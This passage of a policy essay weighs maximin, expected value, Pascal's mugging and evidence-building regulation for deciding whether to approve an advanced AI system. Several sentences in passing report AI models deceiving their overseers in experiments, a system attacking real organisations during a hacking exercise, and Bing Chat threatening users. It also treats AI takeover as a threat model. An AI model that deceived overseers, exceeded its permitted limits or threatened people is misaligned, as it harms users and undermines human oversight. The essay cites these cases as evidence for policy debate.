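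The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is nevertheless reasonable in special circumstances, using conditions that John Rawls had set out in his theory of justice. Gardiner's example is a choice between an option that brings either $100 or being shot, and another that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the probabilities would be foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50. Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, restates the conditions:

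- the people deciding have no reliable information about probabilities;
- they care little for what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option secures;
- the other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes.

Gardiner also requires the dangers to be realistic.

If the warnings are at all credible, AI meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, because few outcomes are worse than human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

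It is less clear whether AI meets the condition about probabilities. Gardiner observes that even official climate probabilities rest largely on expert judgement, and that someone who distrusts such judgement could treat climate change as truly uncertain. Estimates of AI catastrophe give more reason for distrust. But people also know something about how fast capabilities are growing, how well monitors work and how models behave when they recognise a test. Sunstein calls a case like this bounded uncertainty, where people can say only that a probability lies between two limits. A government that trusts the limits of 2% and 18% does not need maximin, because the hold is the best choice at every probability between them.

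The main difficulty is the condition about gains. Sunstein argues that it confines Gardiner's rule to trivial cases, since anyone would remove a possible catastrophe if it meant giving up almost nothing. In real disputes, it means giving up a lot. Sunstein thinks that eliminating the worst scenarios for AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

Gardiner replies that a loss can be large in dollars and still matter little. Suppose the world could avoid any chance of a climate catastrophe, and guarantee everyone a decent life, by getting its additional luxury goods two years later. The goods might be worth an enormous sum, but people could reasonably care little about waiting for them. How much the loss matters depends on how good life would be under the cautious option.

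Gardiner is right about this, but the reply gives less support to permanently refusing advanced AI, because people whose illnesses it might have cured would lose more than luxuries. In Jones's calculations, the prospect of halving the death rate was enough to justify a risk of up to about 25%. People who put more weight on future generations may disagree, but it would be hard to claim that they care little about longer lives.

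In the invented case, a one-year hold gives up very little, as Gardiner's rule requires, but it doesn't secure the minimum because three-quarters of the possible catastrophes remain. The option that removes the danger gives up too much. The rule might apply if developers could build specialised medical and scientific systems that provided 27 of the 30 with no chance of a takeover, because people might well care little about the extra 3 from the more dangerous system. A government attracted to maximin should therefore find out what safer systems could provide.

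*There is no core to precaution* challenges Gardiner more broadly. It draws on the practices of navigators to argue that no single rule can capture precaution. That seems plausible, but Gardiner's conditions are still a useful check on anyone who appeals to the worst case.

### Tokson's argument for regulating AI

Tokson imagines scientists telling an American regulator that a new technology could do enormous harm, but that they cannot quantify the risk precisely. Tokson thinks the regulator should act, and says that many experts on regulation accept precaution when a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. Policymakers should then follow maximin. Tokson considers AI a prime example, because its development is uncertain and most experts in the field see a substantial danger, and therefore prefers regulation to waiting and seeing. The essay supports SB 1047 as a small first step.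 This California bill would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models, but the governor vetoed it later that month.

Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of AI*, also defend a precautionary, maximin approach. They do not think a large-scale AI calamity is likely, and they think extinction is even less likely, but they find enough theoretical and suggestive evidence to take both seriously. Their position is consistent with maximin, which does not require the worst outcome to be likely.

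A bigger problem is that maximin doesn't support the kind of regulation Tokson recommends. Safety requirements and the one-year hold make a catastrophe less likely but don't rule it out. The earlier table doesn't show this, because calculating the −121 already required a probability, the one-in-four chance that the hold makes a dangerous system safe. The next table shows the final outcomes instead, and assumes that the government is unwilling to refuse the system permanently.

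| Option | Safe anyway | Dangerous, but a year's work makes it safe | Dangerous regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve now | 30 | −170 | −170 |
| Hold for a year | 29 | 29 | −171 |

The worst outcome of the hold is −171, because the government might delay the system and suffer the catastrophe anyway. The worst outcome of immediate approval is slightly better, so maximin favours approving the system at once. Minimax regret favours the hold, because its maximum regret is 1, compared with 199 for immediate approval.

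The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson used the example of a dying lake in 1997 to show that maximin and minimax regret can favour different actions. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, but it might also fail or be unnecessary, and it would harm animals that drink the water. The worst outcome is that the lake dies despite the treatment and the animals are harmed too, so maximin favours doing nothing. Minimax regret favours the treatment if the death of the lake is bad enough compared with the harm to the animals. Hansson sides with maximin because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case. Others prefer minimax regret because it counts the benefits that people give up.

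Applied to AI, Hansson's interpretation would make almost every safety measure short of prohibition look worse than doing nothing, since almost any measure can fail. Tokson's conclusion depends on a rule under which making a catastrophe less likely counts as an improvement. Tokson seems to assume such a rule in describing the aim of regulation as reducing a meaningful catastrophic risk, but then both the size of the reduction and the probability matter.

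### The objection that precaution forbids everything

Sunstein's best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that precautions carry risks too. In *Paralyzing principle*, published by the Cato Institute, he argues that the principle gives no guidance because it forbids every course of action, including inaction. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein (2008) describes the popular idea as avoiding steps that will create a risk of harm. Refusing an AI system risks leaving patients without treatments, and delaying it risks letting a less careful developer take the lead. Taken literally, the principle would bar a government from approving, delaying or refusing the system.

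The objection also applies to maximin. In the invented case, refusal is worth 0 whatever happens only on the assumption that nobody else will build the system. If a rival might release an equally dangerous one, the worst outcome of refusing is also −170, and maximin no longer gives the government a reason to prefer refusal.

Defenders reply that Sunstein is attacking a version of the precautionary principle that few people hold. The agricultural economist Alan Randall points out that Sunstein's argument works only if every risk, however small, triggers the principle, and if the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and histories of regulation include many cases where one risk was much larger than the other. Randall agrees with Sunstein that a precaution should not leave people in more danger overall.

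Sunstein accepts some precaution against catastrophes. In *Laws of Fear*, a 2005 book that critics of AI regulation often cite, he calls maximin "an appealing decision rule" under uncertainty and considers it particularly important for extremely bad outcomes. Druzin and colleagues note that the book proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for potentially catastrophic dangers that nobody can assign probabilities to.

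Steel offers a more systematic answer, in which a version of the principle must meet two requirements for its advice to be proportionate. The first is consistency, which means the version must not recommend against the same precaution it recommends. The second is efficiency, which means choosing the least costly precaution among those that pass the first test. To apply both, a government sets a safety target and then adopts the least demanding standard of evidence that still produces consistent advice.

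Suppose the government in the invented case treats any catastrophe that nobody can rule out as a reason for precaution. That rule counts against approving the system, but also against refusing it, because without the system people might fail to stop some future pandemic. The standard of evidence is too low for the rule to favor either choice. The government could raise the standard by considering only dangers with a plausible mechanism and some supporting observations. If the danger from approval meets that standard and the danger from refusal does not, the principle supports refusal.

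Efficiency then limits how much the government should give up. If the target is a probability of catastrophe below 8%, the one-year hold is enough, because it lowers the probability from 10% to 7.5%. A target of 5% would require a three-year hold, which lowers it to about 4.2%. Refusal would also meet both targets, but the government would give up much more.

Steel's method is a good answer to the charge that precaution must forbid everything. The government still has to estimate probabilities, because without an estimate nobody could tell whether a hold met the target. Steel intends the method partly for situations in which people have a vague idea of how likely various outcomes are, which describes AI better than complete ignorance does. The government also has to choose the target, and the comparison of costs is a better guide to that choice than the principle is.

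### Peterson's incoherence result

Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle is logically inconsistent with other reasonable requirements for making decisions. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the more powerful of Peterson's two theorems. It shows that the following four premises cannot all be true:

- **Precaution:** if two options could lead to equally bad disasters, people should prefer the option that is less likely to do so, provided that the difference is large enough and the disasters are not negligibly unlikely.
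- **Trade-offs:** if a good harmless outcome becomes less likely and a worse harmless outcome more likely, some reduction in the chance of disaster exactly makes up for it.
- **Dominance:** people should not prefer an option to one that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
- **Ordering:** people's preferences between options are complete and don't go round in circles.

The main conflict is between precaution and trade-offs. Immediate approval, with a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of +30, is worth 10 on average. Another option, with a 5% chance of catastrophe, a 62% chance of +30 and a 33% chance of 0, is also worth about 10 on average. Someone who makes trade-offs by expected value will consider the two options about equally good. Someone who accepts the precaution premise must prefer the second option, even if its chance of +30 falls from 62% to nothing.

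Peterson concludes that the precaution premise should be rejected. Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic but disputes the premises. The theorem assumes that people can list every possible outcome, but precaution may be most important when they can't. For example, nobody foresaw the destruction of the ozone layer when companies began using chlorofluorocarbons. The precaution premise also compares only the most likely disaster under each option and ignores any others. Finally, supporters of precaution hold that some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit can make up for them, so they have no reason to accept the premise about trade-offs.

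Peterson (2017) notes in a reply, *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, that Boyer-Kassem does not question the theorem's validity. In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) stands by the objections.

Denying that any ordinary benefit can compensate for a greater chance of catastrophe avoids the contradiction. But it implies that a government should give up any amount of medicine and prosperity to reduce that chance from 10% to 9%, assuming one percentage point is a large enough difference. Few people who worry about AI would go that far. The theorem is therefore a serious problem for anyone who gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority. It does not affect someone who gives catastrophe a very large negative value and then calculates, as the government in the invented case does with its −170.

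### Deciding which worst cases count

Somebody has to decide which outcomes belong in the decision table before applying maximin, even though the rule seems to remove the need for a prior. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy. Gardiner rules out far-fetched threats by requiring that dangers be realistic, and Peterson does so by excluding disasters that are negligibly unlikely.

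A probability threshold makes the test precise, but it also makes the decision very sensitive to small differences in the estimated probability. Suppose the government ignores any danger below 1% and applies maximin to the rest. An adviser who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.9% will recommend immediate approval. Another who puts it at 1.1% will recommend permanent refusal, giving up almost 28 on average. Under expected value, both would recommend approval, because both estimates are below the hold's break-even probability of 2%.

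The threshold also brings back the disputes over estimates that made maximin attractive. With a threshold of 1%, a government that relied on the AI experts' median of 3% for extinction would refuse the system, while one that relied on the superforecasters' 0.38% would allow it. A government that cannot trust either figure cannot be sure that the danger is above the threshold, or therefore that maximin applies.

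The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging whether a threat is plausible without estimating its probability. A plausible threat is supported by scientific arguments, which people can assess by their coherence, explanatory power and similarity to known cases. On this view, a threat can be plausible even if people think it will almost certainly not happen. An AI takeover has a better claim to plausibility than many imagined disasters, because researchers can describe the steps that could lead to it and have observed some of the behaviour involved, such as models deceiving their overseers in experiments.

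This test is useful for deciding what to investigate, and it keeps a new danger from being dismissed merely because nobody can calculate its probability. But combined with maximin, it gives too much weight to any plausible argument, because a danger with a one-in-a-million chance could settle the decision as long as its mechanism made sense. If someone then produced an equally coherent argument that refusing AI could lead to catastrophe, the government would be back in the position Sunstein describes. To escape it, the advisers would have to say which catastrophe was more likely.

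### Whether international law requires precaution

Druzin and colleagues combine the precautionary principle with the right to life to argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

Precaution has been regarded as a general principle of international law. Treaties on climate change, marine pollution, biodiversity and dangerous chemicals refer to it, and it has spread from environmental protection into public health. In 2011, judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described a trend towards making it part of customary law, which binds states without a specific treaty. They also treated precaution as part of a state's duty of due diligence, which applies when the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

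The right to life provides a way to enforce the duty, because human rights courts and committees already hear complaints against states. In 2019 the United Nations Human Rights Committee interpreted the right as requiring states to respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody has yet died. It later considered the danger that sea levels 10 to 15 years in the future would pose to islanders. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to dangerous activities such as running a waste site near homes. Human rights law does not bind AI companies directly, so governments would have to assess the dangers and then license and supervise the companies.

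Several authorities that Druzin and colleagues cite, however, suggest that precaution has a limited or unsettled place in international law. A panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. At least one scholar has argued that general international law applies it only to the environment. In a 2010 dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to treat a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof. When the Human Rights Committee expressly endorsed precaution, it was discussing environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development.

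Applying these rulings to AI is therefore a considerable step. A waste site is a known hazard, and the only doubt is when or whether it will kill someone, whereas experts disagree about whether the danger from AI exists at all. Druzin and colleagues start from the claim that the risk is generally agreed to be above zero, but "plausible indications" and "reasonably foreseeable" are stricter tests. A state that considered an AI takeover far-fetched would deny that the duty applied, and a court would have to decide how credible the danger was.

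There is better support for the weaker claim that international law allows states to take precautions before anyone has proved a danger. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's appeal judges accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a qualified and respected scientific opinion even if most scientists disagree. A government that held back a foreign company's AI system could make a similar argument if the company's home country challenged the hold under trade rules.

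Even if the government in the invented case had a binding duty to regulate, it would still have to decide how. Rio refers only to cost-effective measures, and Druzin and colleagues do not specify what form regulation should take. The government could claim to meet this duty by refusing the system, delaying it for a year or approving it under strict supervision.

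## Checking that the argument does not justify too much

In the invented case, a catastrophe is worse than a good outcome by 200, which gives the one-year hold a break-even probability of 2%. If somebody persuaded the government that the loss would be 4 billion, perhaps by counting everyone who might ever live, the break-even probability would fall to 1 / (0.25 × 4 billion), or one in a billion. Few people could confidently say that a danger is less likely than that, so anyone could obtain a hold on almost any technology by describing a worse catastrophe, without offering evidence for it.

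A larger loss would also justify giving up more for precaution. At the advisers' figure of 10%, the hold's benefits are worth 5 on average with the original loss and 100 million with a loss of 4 billion. A safe system is worth only 30 on the same scale.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they think God's existence unlikely, because any chance of eternal happiness outweighs whatever they give up in this life. Yudkowsky coined the name "Pascal's mugging" for a version without infinite rewards. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) retells the best-known form, which Bostrom wrote in 2009. A mugger claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return for his wallet. If Pascal gives the claim a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days on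 average. If he thinks it less likely, the mugger can promise more. The encyclopedia article *Pascal's mugging* explains that for any probability above zero, some finite reward makes the deal worthwhile.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger talks about humanity's future instead of magic. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years with an average population of a billion, about ten quadrillion people could still be born. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a quadrillion would then save ten lives on average, which is more than most people could save with the money in their wallet.

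Critics see the same reasoning in warnings about AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that anyone who counts all possible future lives must make preventing extinction everyone's constant top priority, however improbable extinction is. They also object to a less extreme version, in which even a 1% risk to billions of lives could seem to justify stopping AI development. They think nobody has a sound method for arriving at the 1%. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) says that people who call for urgent action on existential risks should explain either where their precautions would stop or why they do not attend mass.

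### The reply that the probabilities are not tiny

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that most people who work on AI safety do not think the risk is extremely small. Societies also routinely take precautions against one-in-a-million risks. Cycling 35 miles carries about that risk of death, and people don't regard wearing a helmet as giving in to Pascal's mugging. The median superforecaster's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, 0.38%, is 3,800 times as high.

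The break-even formula also shows how much an argument depends on enormous stakes. At a probability of 10%, the hold is worthwhile if the loss is more than 40 times the hold's cost. At 0.38%, the loss has to be about 1,050 times the cost, and at one in a billion, 4 billion times. A government that accepts the advisers' 10% could therefore ignore all future generations and still have a good reason to impose the hold.

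How much a measure would reduce the risk matters too. Someone who puts the danger at 10% but proposes a measure that would remove only a billionth of it is relying on huge stakes, just as the mugger does.

The reply works only if the percentages have some basis. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), an essay on a blog that examines arguments from the effective altruism movement, criticises people who defend a doubtful claim by saying that it deserves at least a 1% probability, and that 1% is enough when the stakes are high. People can invent any number of claims with high stakes, but no more than a hundred mutually exclusive ones can each have a 1% chance. For example, the essay puts the probability that everybody will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, because the idea is implausible and nobody has given any evidence for it.

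The defence also becomes weaker each time an argument relies on it. If an argument depends on three independent claims, each with a 1% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the people the essay criticises, replies that reasonable people disagree about which claims are initially implausible, and that neither side can treat its priors as the default. Yetter-Chappell adds that people insure their houses without expecting a fire. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes the probability is negligible until proven otherwise. But insurers have records of fires, and a government still needs some reason for choosing 1% instead of one in a billion. The advisers' 10% comes from a chain of claims that the government can examine, although the figure for harmful aims rests mostly on judgement.

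### Ignoring very small probabilities

The simplest way to stop the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Monton (2019) recommends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. Proposed thresholds vary widely. Reflective Altruism reports about one in 100,000 for the Marquis de Condorcet, one in a million for Émile Borel, and one in two quadrillion for Monton. We would dismiss the one-in-a-billion story about the new system under Condorcet's or Borel's threshold, but not under Monton's.

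Part of Monton's argument is that people live only once, so someone who keeps accepting long shots will almost certainly die before one succeeds. A good average over countless lifetimes is little comfort to that person. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, replies that how well the world goes depends on many people's decisions, so their long shots can work out well overall. That reply is less convincing when the gamble is humanity's survival, because nobody can make up for a loss with later gambles.

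The main difficulty with a probability threshold is that whether a risk falls below it depends on how people describe the risk. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* notes that a 1-in-100 risk per century is the same as a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. A 10% risk spread over a year is about one in five million per minute, so a government that ignored any risk below one in a million could approve a very dangerous system one minute at a time. Barrington (2022) adds in *Deontological decision theory* that people who ignore improbable outcomes become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

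People are also bad at judging which risks are small enough to ignore. Wilkinson cites experiments in which many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and others would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a better reason to ignore some tiny probabilities, which is that the evidence is often too coarse to establish them. An adviser who says "one in a billion" usually couldn't explain why the figure isn't one in a trillion. That is a good reason not to base policy on the figure, but it doesn't show that the true probability is zero.

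### Putting a limit on how bad an outcome can be

A government could instead cap the loss it enters in the formula. With a cap of 1 million, the hold's break-even probability could not fall below one in 250,000, however terrible the story. Economists often do something similar by assuming bounded utility, which means that the value they assign to outcomes levels off toward a limit as the outcomes get better or worse.

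The problem with limiting how much a harm can count is that a harm near the limit can become vastly worse while counting for only slightly more. Suppose the death of everyone alive reached 99.5% of the limit. A government using this scale would prefer a 99% chance of a disaster a billion times worse, with a 1% chance of no harm, to the certain death of everyone alive. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, are especially sceptical of limits on harm, since another year of suffering does not seem less bad because many years came before it.

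A limit on total value also makes decisions depend on things that nobody can affect. If enough good things had happened in distant galaxies long ago, total value might already be close to the limit, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would hardly count as an improvement.

### Accepting the conclusion

Wilkinson accepts that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit can be better than a smaller benefit that is guaranteed, and calls this view fanaticism. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. A fanatic will choose the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

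Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive too, but argues that rejecting it leads to something worse. Suppose a donor rejects fanaticism and does not consider a particular long shot better than a safe choice. The donor is also uncertain how much good and bad happened in the ancient Indus Valley, which nothing they do now can change. Adding this uncertainty to both options can make the long shot better overall, meaning that it has at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some levels.

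The donor could spend years studying the Indus Valley and remove the uncertainty. The donor knows in advance that, whatever the research revealed, they would conclude that the long shot was no better than the safe choice. Yet until the research is done, they have to judge the long shot better. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism. A donor could avoid this by letting the ranking depend on what happened in the ancient world, but that is hardly an improvement.

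The argument makes it harder to dismiss fanaticism as a simple mistake. But a government that accepted fanaticism would still have to decide how to respond to each person who, like Pascal's mugger, makes a very improbable claim about enormous stakes.

### Why every theory has an unwelcome consequence

Beckstead and Thomas prove that finding a better theory would not solve this problem. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years, with a 99.9% chance of working. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each seems well worth accepting. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a one-in-10²¹ chance of working, and dies that night.

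Any theory for ranking such gambles must have at least one of these properties:

- **Recklessness:** it recommends giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain.
- **Timidity:** it sometimes permits people to refuse an arbitrarily large increase in a benefit because its probability would fall very slightly.
- **Non-transitivity:** it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

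The result also holds for harms, which matter more for precaution. A reckless government would accept a certain great harm to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently worse one. A timid government would sometimes refuse to make a disaster far smaller if that made it slightly more likely.

With a few mild assumptions, recklessness also implies that any chance of an infinite benefit is better than any finite benefit. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite benefits are impossible. If these descendants were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything on looking for one instead of building a utopia. Timidity can also favor strange long shots when value has an upper limit and the past was almost certainly wonderful. In that case, an act that helps a few people only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true can be better than one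 that helps everyone if the theory is false.

Philosophers have not resolved the paradox, but the government in the invented case can choose the hold without a resolution. At a 10% probability and a loss of 200, the hold is the best choice under expected value, and it remains so if the government also ignores probabilities below one in a million or refuses to count any loss above 200. A case for precaution is much weaker if it depends on choosing one of these theories over another.

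### The symmetry test

The oldest objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, including some who would punish people for believing in the wrong one. Häggström used this objection in a 2016 book to distinguish the wager from concern about existential risk. Munthe replies that the objection applies to both, because people can imagine many ways for a catastrophe to happen and the precautions against them may conflict.

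This suggests a test based on Sunstein's objection that precautions carry risks too. For every untestable harm from going ahead, the government should ask whether there is an equally well-supported untestable harm from holding back. Munthe's lecture slides, *The Price of Precaution*, list AI among the technologies that people might need to prevent some other extreme danger, so stopping its development could create such a danger.

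Suppose that approving the system has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a loss of 4 billion, and that the hold would remove a quarter of this risk. The hold would then reduce the expected loss by 1, which is exactly what it costs. Someone else then suggests, with equally little evidence, that the hold has a one-in-four-billion chance of causing an equally large loss by delaying a cure for some future plague. The two expected effects cancel out, so the government has no reason to accept the ordinary cost of the hold.

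However, stories rarely cancel exactly. Barrett writes in *In Defence of Moderation* that it would be "suspiciously convenient" if tiny chances of infinite value always cancelled exactly. Even with finite stakes, if the loss in both stories were 4 trillion, each would shift the balance by 1,000, and a 1% difference between their probabilities would be worth ten times the cost of the hold. But nobody can estimate a one-in-a-billion probability to within 1%, so a government has no good reason to act on such a difference.

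Evidence for a specific mechanism is a reason to give one unconfirmed harm more weight than another. Tomasik's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* compares two new pesticides, each tested in one preliminary study. One study strongly suggests that the pesticide causes cancer, while the other shows no sign of this. A regulator who assumed the worst about anything unproven would treat the pesticides alike, but one who used even rough probabilities would restrict the first more tightly. Similarly, Mythos 5's attacks on real organisations during AISI's hacking exercise gave people some reason to expect that capable systems will exceed their limits. It is harder to name an observation suggesting that a one-year delay will expose humanity to a plague.

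There is much better evidence for the harm of a rival developing the system first, because companies and countries do compete to build advanced AI. This harm therefore has to be estimated, not assumed to cancel the danger. Suppose that, during the hold, a rival might release a system that would replace the government's, with the same 10% risk of catastrophe and the same benefits if safe. The hold is still better than immediate approval unless the chance of such a release is above 80%. If the rival's system had a 20% risk of catastrophe, that threshold would fall to 16%. The government should therefore find out how close its rivals are to releasing a system and how careful they would be.

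The balance also depends on how much the government gives up. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of a plague that would be as bad as the AI catastrophe and that only the new system could stop. The one-year hold then loses about 0.2 on average because of the plague, but a permanent refusal loses about 16 over a century.

### Limiting what precaution may cost

Even a danger that passes the symmetry test can seem to justify unlimited precaution, a problem Munthe calls the black hole challenge. If a possible harm is bad enough, there always seems to be a reason to spend more time and money investigating it, until nothing is left for anything else. Munthe asks how an ethics that takes existential risks seriously can limit the burdens of precaution, which include direct costs, lost benefits and any new risks the precautions create.

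Steel's requirement to choose the least costly effective precaution does not answer this, because it leaves open how much safety to aim for. Häggström replies that advocates of work on existential risk want only moderate efforts, and that the evidence for these risks is better than the evidence for Pascal's hell. Munthe answers that the advocates still have to justify stopping at moderate efforts, and that any minimum standard of evidence looks arbitrary if the size of the harm was the reason for worrying about uncertain dangers. This answer is strong against anyone who relies on the size of the harm alone, but weaker against someone who assumes a limited loss and a probability of several per cent, because the formula itself then sets a maximum cost for precautions.

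One of Munthe's solutions is to look for an option that is good enough. Once such an option exists, both taking more risk and making further sacrifices for safety become harder to justify. Munthe argues that the standard has to be absolute, because a compromise between the available options could be unnecessary if they are all excellent and inadequate if they are all terrible. Under an absolute standard, society would not have to abandon clean water or the fight against antibiotic resistance to prepare to escape to other stars.

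If each year of delay removed a quarter of the remaining risk, a government that considered a 2% risk good enough would end the hold after six years. Without such a standard, the formula would keep the hold in place for 65 years if the loss were 4 billion. But Munthe does not say how to decide what is good enough, and many people would consider a 2% chance of extinction far too high.

Munthe slightly prefers the practical solution of fixing in advance the points at which a precaution will end. People are reluctant to start ambitious projects without a clear plan, and reluctant to stop once they have started. Without a limit, they may therefore ignore an existential risk or keep spending on a lesser one long after doing so stops making sense. The limit can be somewhat arbitrary, because its purpose is to make reasonable precaution workable rather than to identify the perfect amount. This argument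 explains well why a government should have a limit but offers little help in choosing one.

### Questions that separate AI from an alien invasion

Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments do not worry much about alien invasions, and that nobody would believe a forecast of an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years without asking for evidence. A government should ask the same questions about AI as about an alien invasion. It should also ask them about each claim about AI separately, since a one-in-a-billion story about an AI tormenting trillions of minds forever would justify precaution no better than the claim about aliens.

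1. Has anyone observed steps towards the harm? Companies are building more capable AI systems, and some models have deceived their overseers in experiments. Nobody has detected an approaching fleet.
2. What does the probability rest on? Advisers can divide an AI takeover into steps and give evidence for several of them. The 80% for aliens is only a number.
3. How much would the proposed measure change the probability? The advisers can defend or revise their estimate that the hold removes a quarter of the risk. It is hard to say what would make an alien invasion less likely.
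4. How large does the loss have to be before the measure is worthwhile? For the hold, 40 times its cost is enough at a 10% probability. If the answer is in the billions, the size of the harm is doing nearly all the work.
5. Is there an equally well-supported danger on the other side? A government can investigate whether a rival would overtake it. But aliens who would attack a planet for arming itself are as easy to imagine as aliens who would attack it for being defenceless.
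6. What evidence would lower the estimate? Someone who worries about AI can name results that would be reassuring, such as models that almost never break safety rules they are able to follow. Someone who says that the aliens will stay undetectable until they land has ruled out any reassuring result.

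## Choosing the measure, its trigger and the condition for lifting it

A danger that remains a concern after those questions may still justify only a mild measure. A government can use the break-even formula, p > C / (rL), to match the measure to the strength of the case. The table applies the formula to five measures in the invented example. The figures for the hold and the ban are the same as before, and the rest are newly invented for illustration.

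| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Break-even probability | How easily the government could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting by developers | 0.01 | 2% | 0.25% | Immediately |
| Outside testing | 0.1 | 10% | 0.5% | Immediately |
| Safeguards on the system's use | 0.3 | 15% | 1% | Within weeks |
| One-year hold | 1 | 25% | 2% | After a year, unless it becomes permanent |
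| Ban | 30 | 100% | 15% | With difficulty, once researchers and investors have left |

Each row compares one measure with immediate approval. A government that accepted the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% should require only reporting, but one that accepted the AI experts' estimate of 3% would have reason to adopt any measure except the ban.

Cheap measures can also be combined to remove as much of the risk as the hold does, at less than half the cost. If their effects are independent, reporting, testing and safeguards together leave 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.85, or 75%, of the risk. The advisers' 10% would fall to 7.5%, which is still high enough to justify the hold as well.

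### Measures that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a lack of evidence is a reason to pass some rules now, although opponents of early AI regulation often cite it as a reason to wait. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but it makes no sense to postpone process rules that would improve that understanding.

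They propose 15 goals of this kind:

- Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks, protect whistleblowers, and let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors.
- Developers would register their most advanced systems and document each system's basic features, their own risk assessments, assessments by independent outsiders, plans for reducing risks to society, monitoring after release, security, computing resources, shutdown procedures and serious incidents.
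- The authorities would see all this documentation in full and the public would see an edited version, and AI-generated content would carry labels.

By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union fully met nine of the goals and partly met five more. Britain and the United States each fully met only one, by having a government AI institute.

Companies have a reason not to collect this information voluntarily. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice to engineers not to describe a product's dangers in emails, because an opposing lawyer could later show the emails to a jury. A duty to document dangers would remove the advantage of staying silent. Casper and colleagues also cite Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them, so other developers could not learn from the incident.

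Casper and colleagues argue that industries have historically used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic measures. Casper and colleagues print these statements beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress who opposed regulating AI, and invite readers to guess which is which. S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

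These precedents show that a demand for proof can be a delaying tactic, but they are weak evidence about AI. Someone who correctly believed a danger to be unproven would use much the same words as someone trying to hide it, so the resemblance does little to tell the two apart. Smoking also killed people whom researchers could count, and regulators who waited eventually got their proof, though many people died in the meantime. Tobacco companies denied that their products were dangerous, whereas the heads of several AI companies publicly warn about theirs.

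A recent study casts some doubt on the idea that industry might distort the evidence through public comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 possible US regulations and other government requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil society and government bodies cited more research and law. They found little sign that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But the study doesn't cover the research that companies fund or the test results they withhold, which worry Casper and colleagues more.

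Reporting rules also take more work than their supporters tend to admit. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes this problem with the fixed safety requirements Anthropic wrote for its own future models. Requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest dangers are missing from the list. A company can rewrite its policy when this happens, but a legislature may take years to amend a law. Governments should therefore require information that would be useful under many theories of the danger, such as incident reports, and leave the details of testing to a body that can change them.

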